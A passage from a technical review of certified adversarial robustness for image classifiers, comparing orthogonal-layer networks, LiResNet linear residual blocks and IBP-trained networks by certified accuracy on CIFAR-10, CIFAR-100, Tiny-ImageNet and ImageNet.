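| 40 | 54.4% | 38.9% | 28.0% | 8.7% |

Singla and Feizi describe SOC's performance as largely consistent across depths. This is fair for CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 certified accuracy fell by 7.6 points between 20 and 40 layers. Clean accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 71.6%. Among correctly classified images, the share with a wide enough gap between class scores to be certified dropped from 81% to 76%.

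The certificate doesn't weaken with depth, so the decline must come from what the networks learned. Shrinking gradients are an unlikely cause. The layers that reduce the resolution discard some channels, but every network has five such layers, regardless of depth. The choice of orthogonal layer matters, because BCOP fell much further under the same constraint. BCOP can represent only some orthogonal convolutions, and Singla and Feizi note that its underlying matrices are hard to optimise.

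The constraint also makes additional layers less useful than in an ordinary network. Without activations, 40 orthogonal layers could compute only what a single orthogonal matrix can. Orthogonal layers also can't enlarge small but important differences between two images or shrink irrelevant ones, as ordinary layers can, so the network has to separate the classes through rotations and the reordering in MaxMin. Certificates at 36/255 are still possible in principle, since a function with a constant of 1 can separate images that are far enough apart, but finding such a function by training is harder.

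*Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021) attributes the shallowness of Lipschitz networks mainly to a lack of shortcuts, normalisation and suitable initial weights. But ordinary shortcuts and batch normalisation can both break the Lipschitz constraint. If $Q$ is orthogonal, $x + Qx$ can be twice as long as $x$. Halving the sum restores a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but the block can shrink vectors in some directions to zero.

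### Linear residual blocks

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, kept the shortcuts and dropped the requirement that every layer have a constant of 1. Their network, LiResNet, uses blocks of the form

$$x + \mathrm{Conv}(x),$$

with an activation only after the addition. A normal residual branch contains activations, so its constant $c$ leads to the usual bound of $1 + c$ for the block. The linear block is equivalent to one convolution, and a standard iterative method can estimate its constant directly. If the convolution computes $-x/2$, the estimate is 0.5 instead of 1.5.

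The certificate still depends on the product of the layers' constants, which the training loss keeps small. The loss raises each wrong class's score by the most that a perturbation could increase it relative to the correct class's score, then applies cross-entropy to the adjusted scores. Hu and colleagues adjusted the scores of all wrong classes, while an earlier version penalised only the closest competitor. Their change made little difference on CIFAR-10 but added 1.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

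They compared three designs with 256 channels and the same loss, again at a Euclidean limit of 36/255. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, then on CIFAR-100.

| Blocks | Plain network | Ordinary ResNet | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% / 36.5% | 60.3% / 33.5% | 65.5% / 37.2% |
| 12 | 59.2% / 35.0% | 60.0% / 33.5% | 66.3% / 37.8% |
| 18 | training failed | 60.1% / 33.6% | 66.6% / 38.0% |

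The ordinary ResNet remained trainable but gained nothing from depth, as would be expected if the looser bound for each block offset any benefit. LiResNet improved with each increase in depth, but tripling its depth added only 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100. The deeper networks also had more parameters, so depth may not account for all of the improvement.

As in adversarial training, more data helped more than depth did. Adding synthetic images raised the certified accuracy of a 12-block LiResNet with 512 channels from 66.9% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a 12-block network with 86 million parameters that reached 35.0% certified accuracy and 45.6% clean accuracy. Running certification on all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image, had certified a larger share of ImageNet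 at the same limit, but its guarantees are probabilistic and it needs around 100,000 extra predictions per image.

### Comparing the certificates

The two approaches' certified accuracies look comparable only if one ignores the limits. The table combines the best results from CTBENCH with Hu and colleagues' 2023 records.

| Network | Dataset | Perturbation limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
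|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| Seven layers, MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| Seven layers, MTL-IBP | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 per value | 36.0% | 27.7% |
| LiResNet, 12 blocks | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 36/255 | 82.1% | 70.1% |
| LiResNet, 12 blocks | CIFAR-100 | Euclidean length 36/255 | 55.5% | 41.5% |
| LiResNet, 12 blocks | Tiny-ImageNet | Euclidean length 36/255 | 46.7% | 33.6% |
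| LiResNet, 12 blocks | ImageNet | Euclidean length 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |

A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 levels. If it changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, each can change by only 0.65 levels, well below the limits in the IBP tests. An ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same length spread evenly allows less than a tenth of a level each.

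Depth also causes different problems for each approach. Each additional layer tends to loosen the intervals in IBP, and training compensates by restricting the weights, so little looseness may remain by the end. At 8/255 per value, the MTL-IBP network withstood attacks on 36.0% of images and had proofs for 35.4%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.6 points. The drawback is lower clean accuracy, at 54.3% compared with 78.7% for the same architecture after PGD training. An orthogonal layer doesn't loosen the certificate, but it can't magnify the differences that would help separate the classes.

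For perturbations of up to 8/255 per value, a better verifier alone would therefore do little to close the gap between certified accuracy and the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack. An adversarially trained WRN-94-16 reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, about twice the best certified accuracy in CTBENCH.
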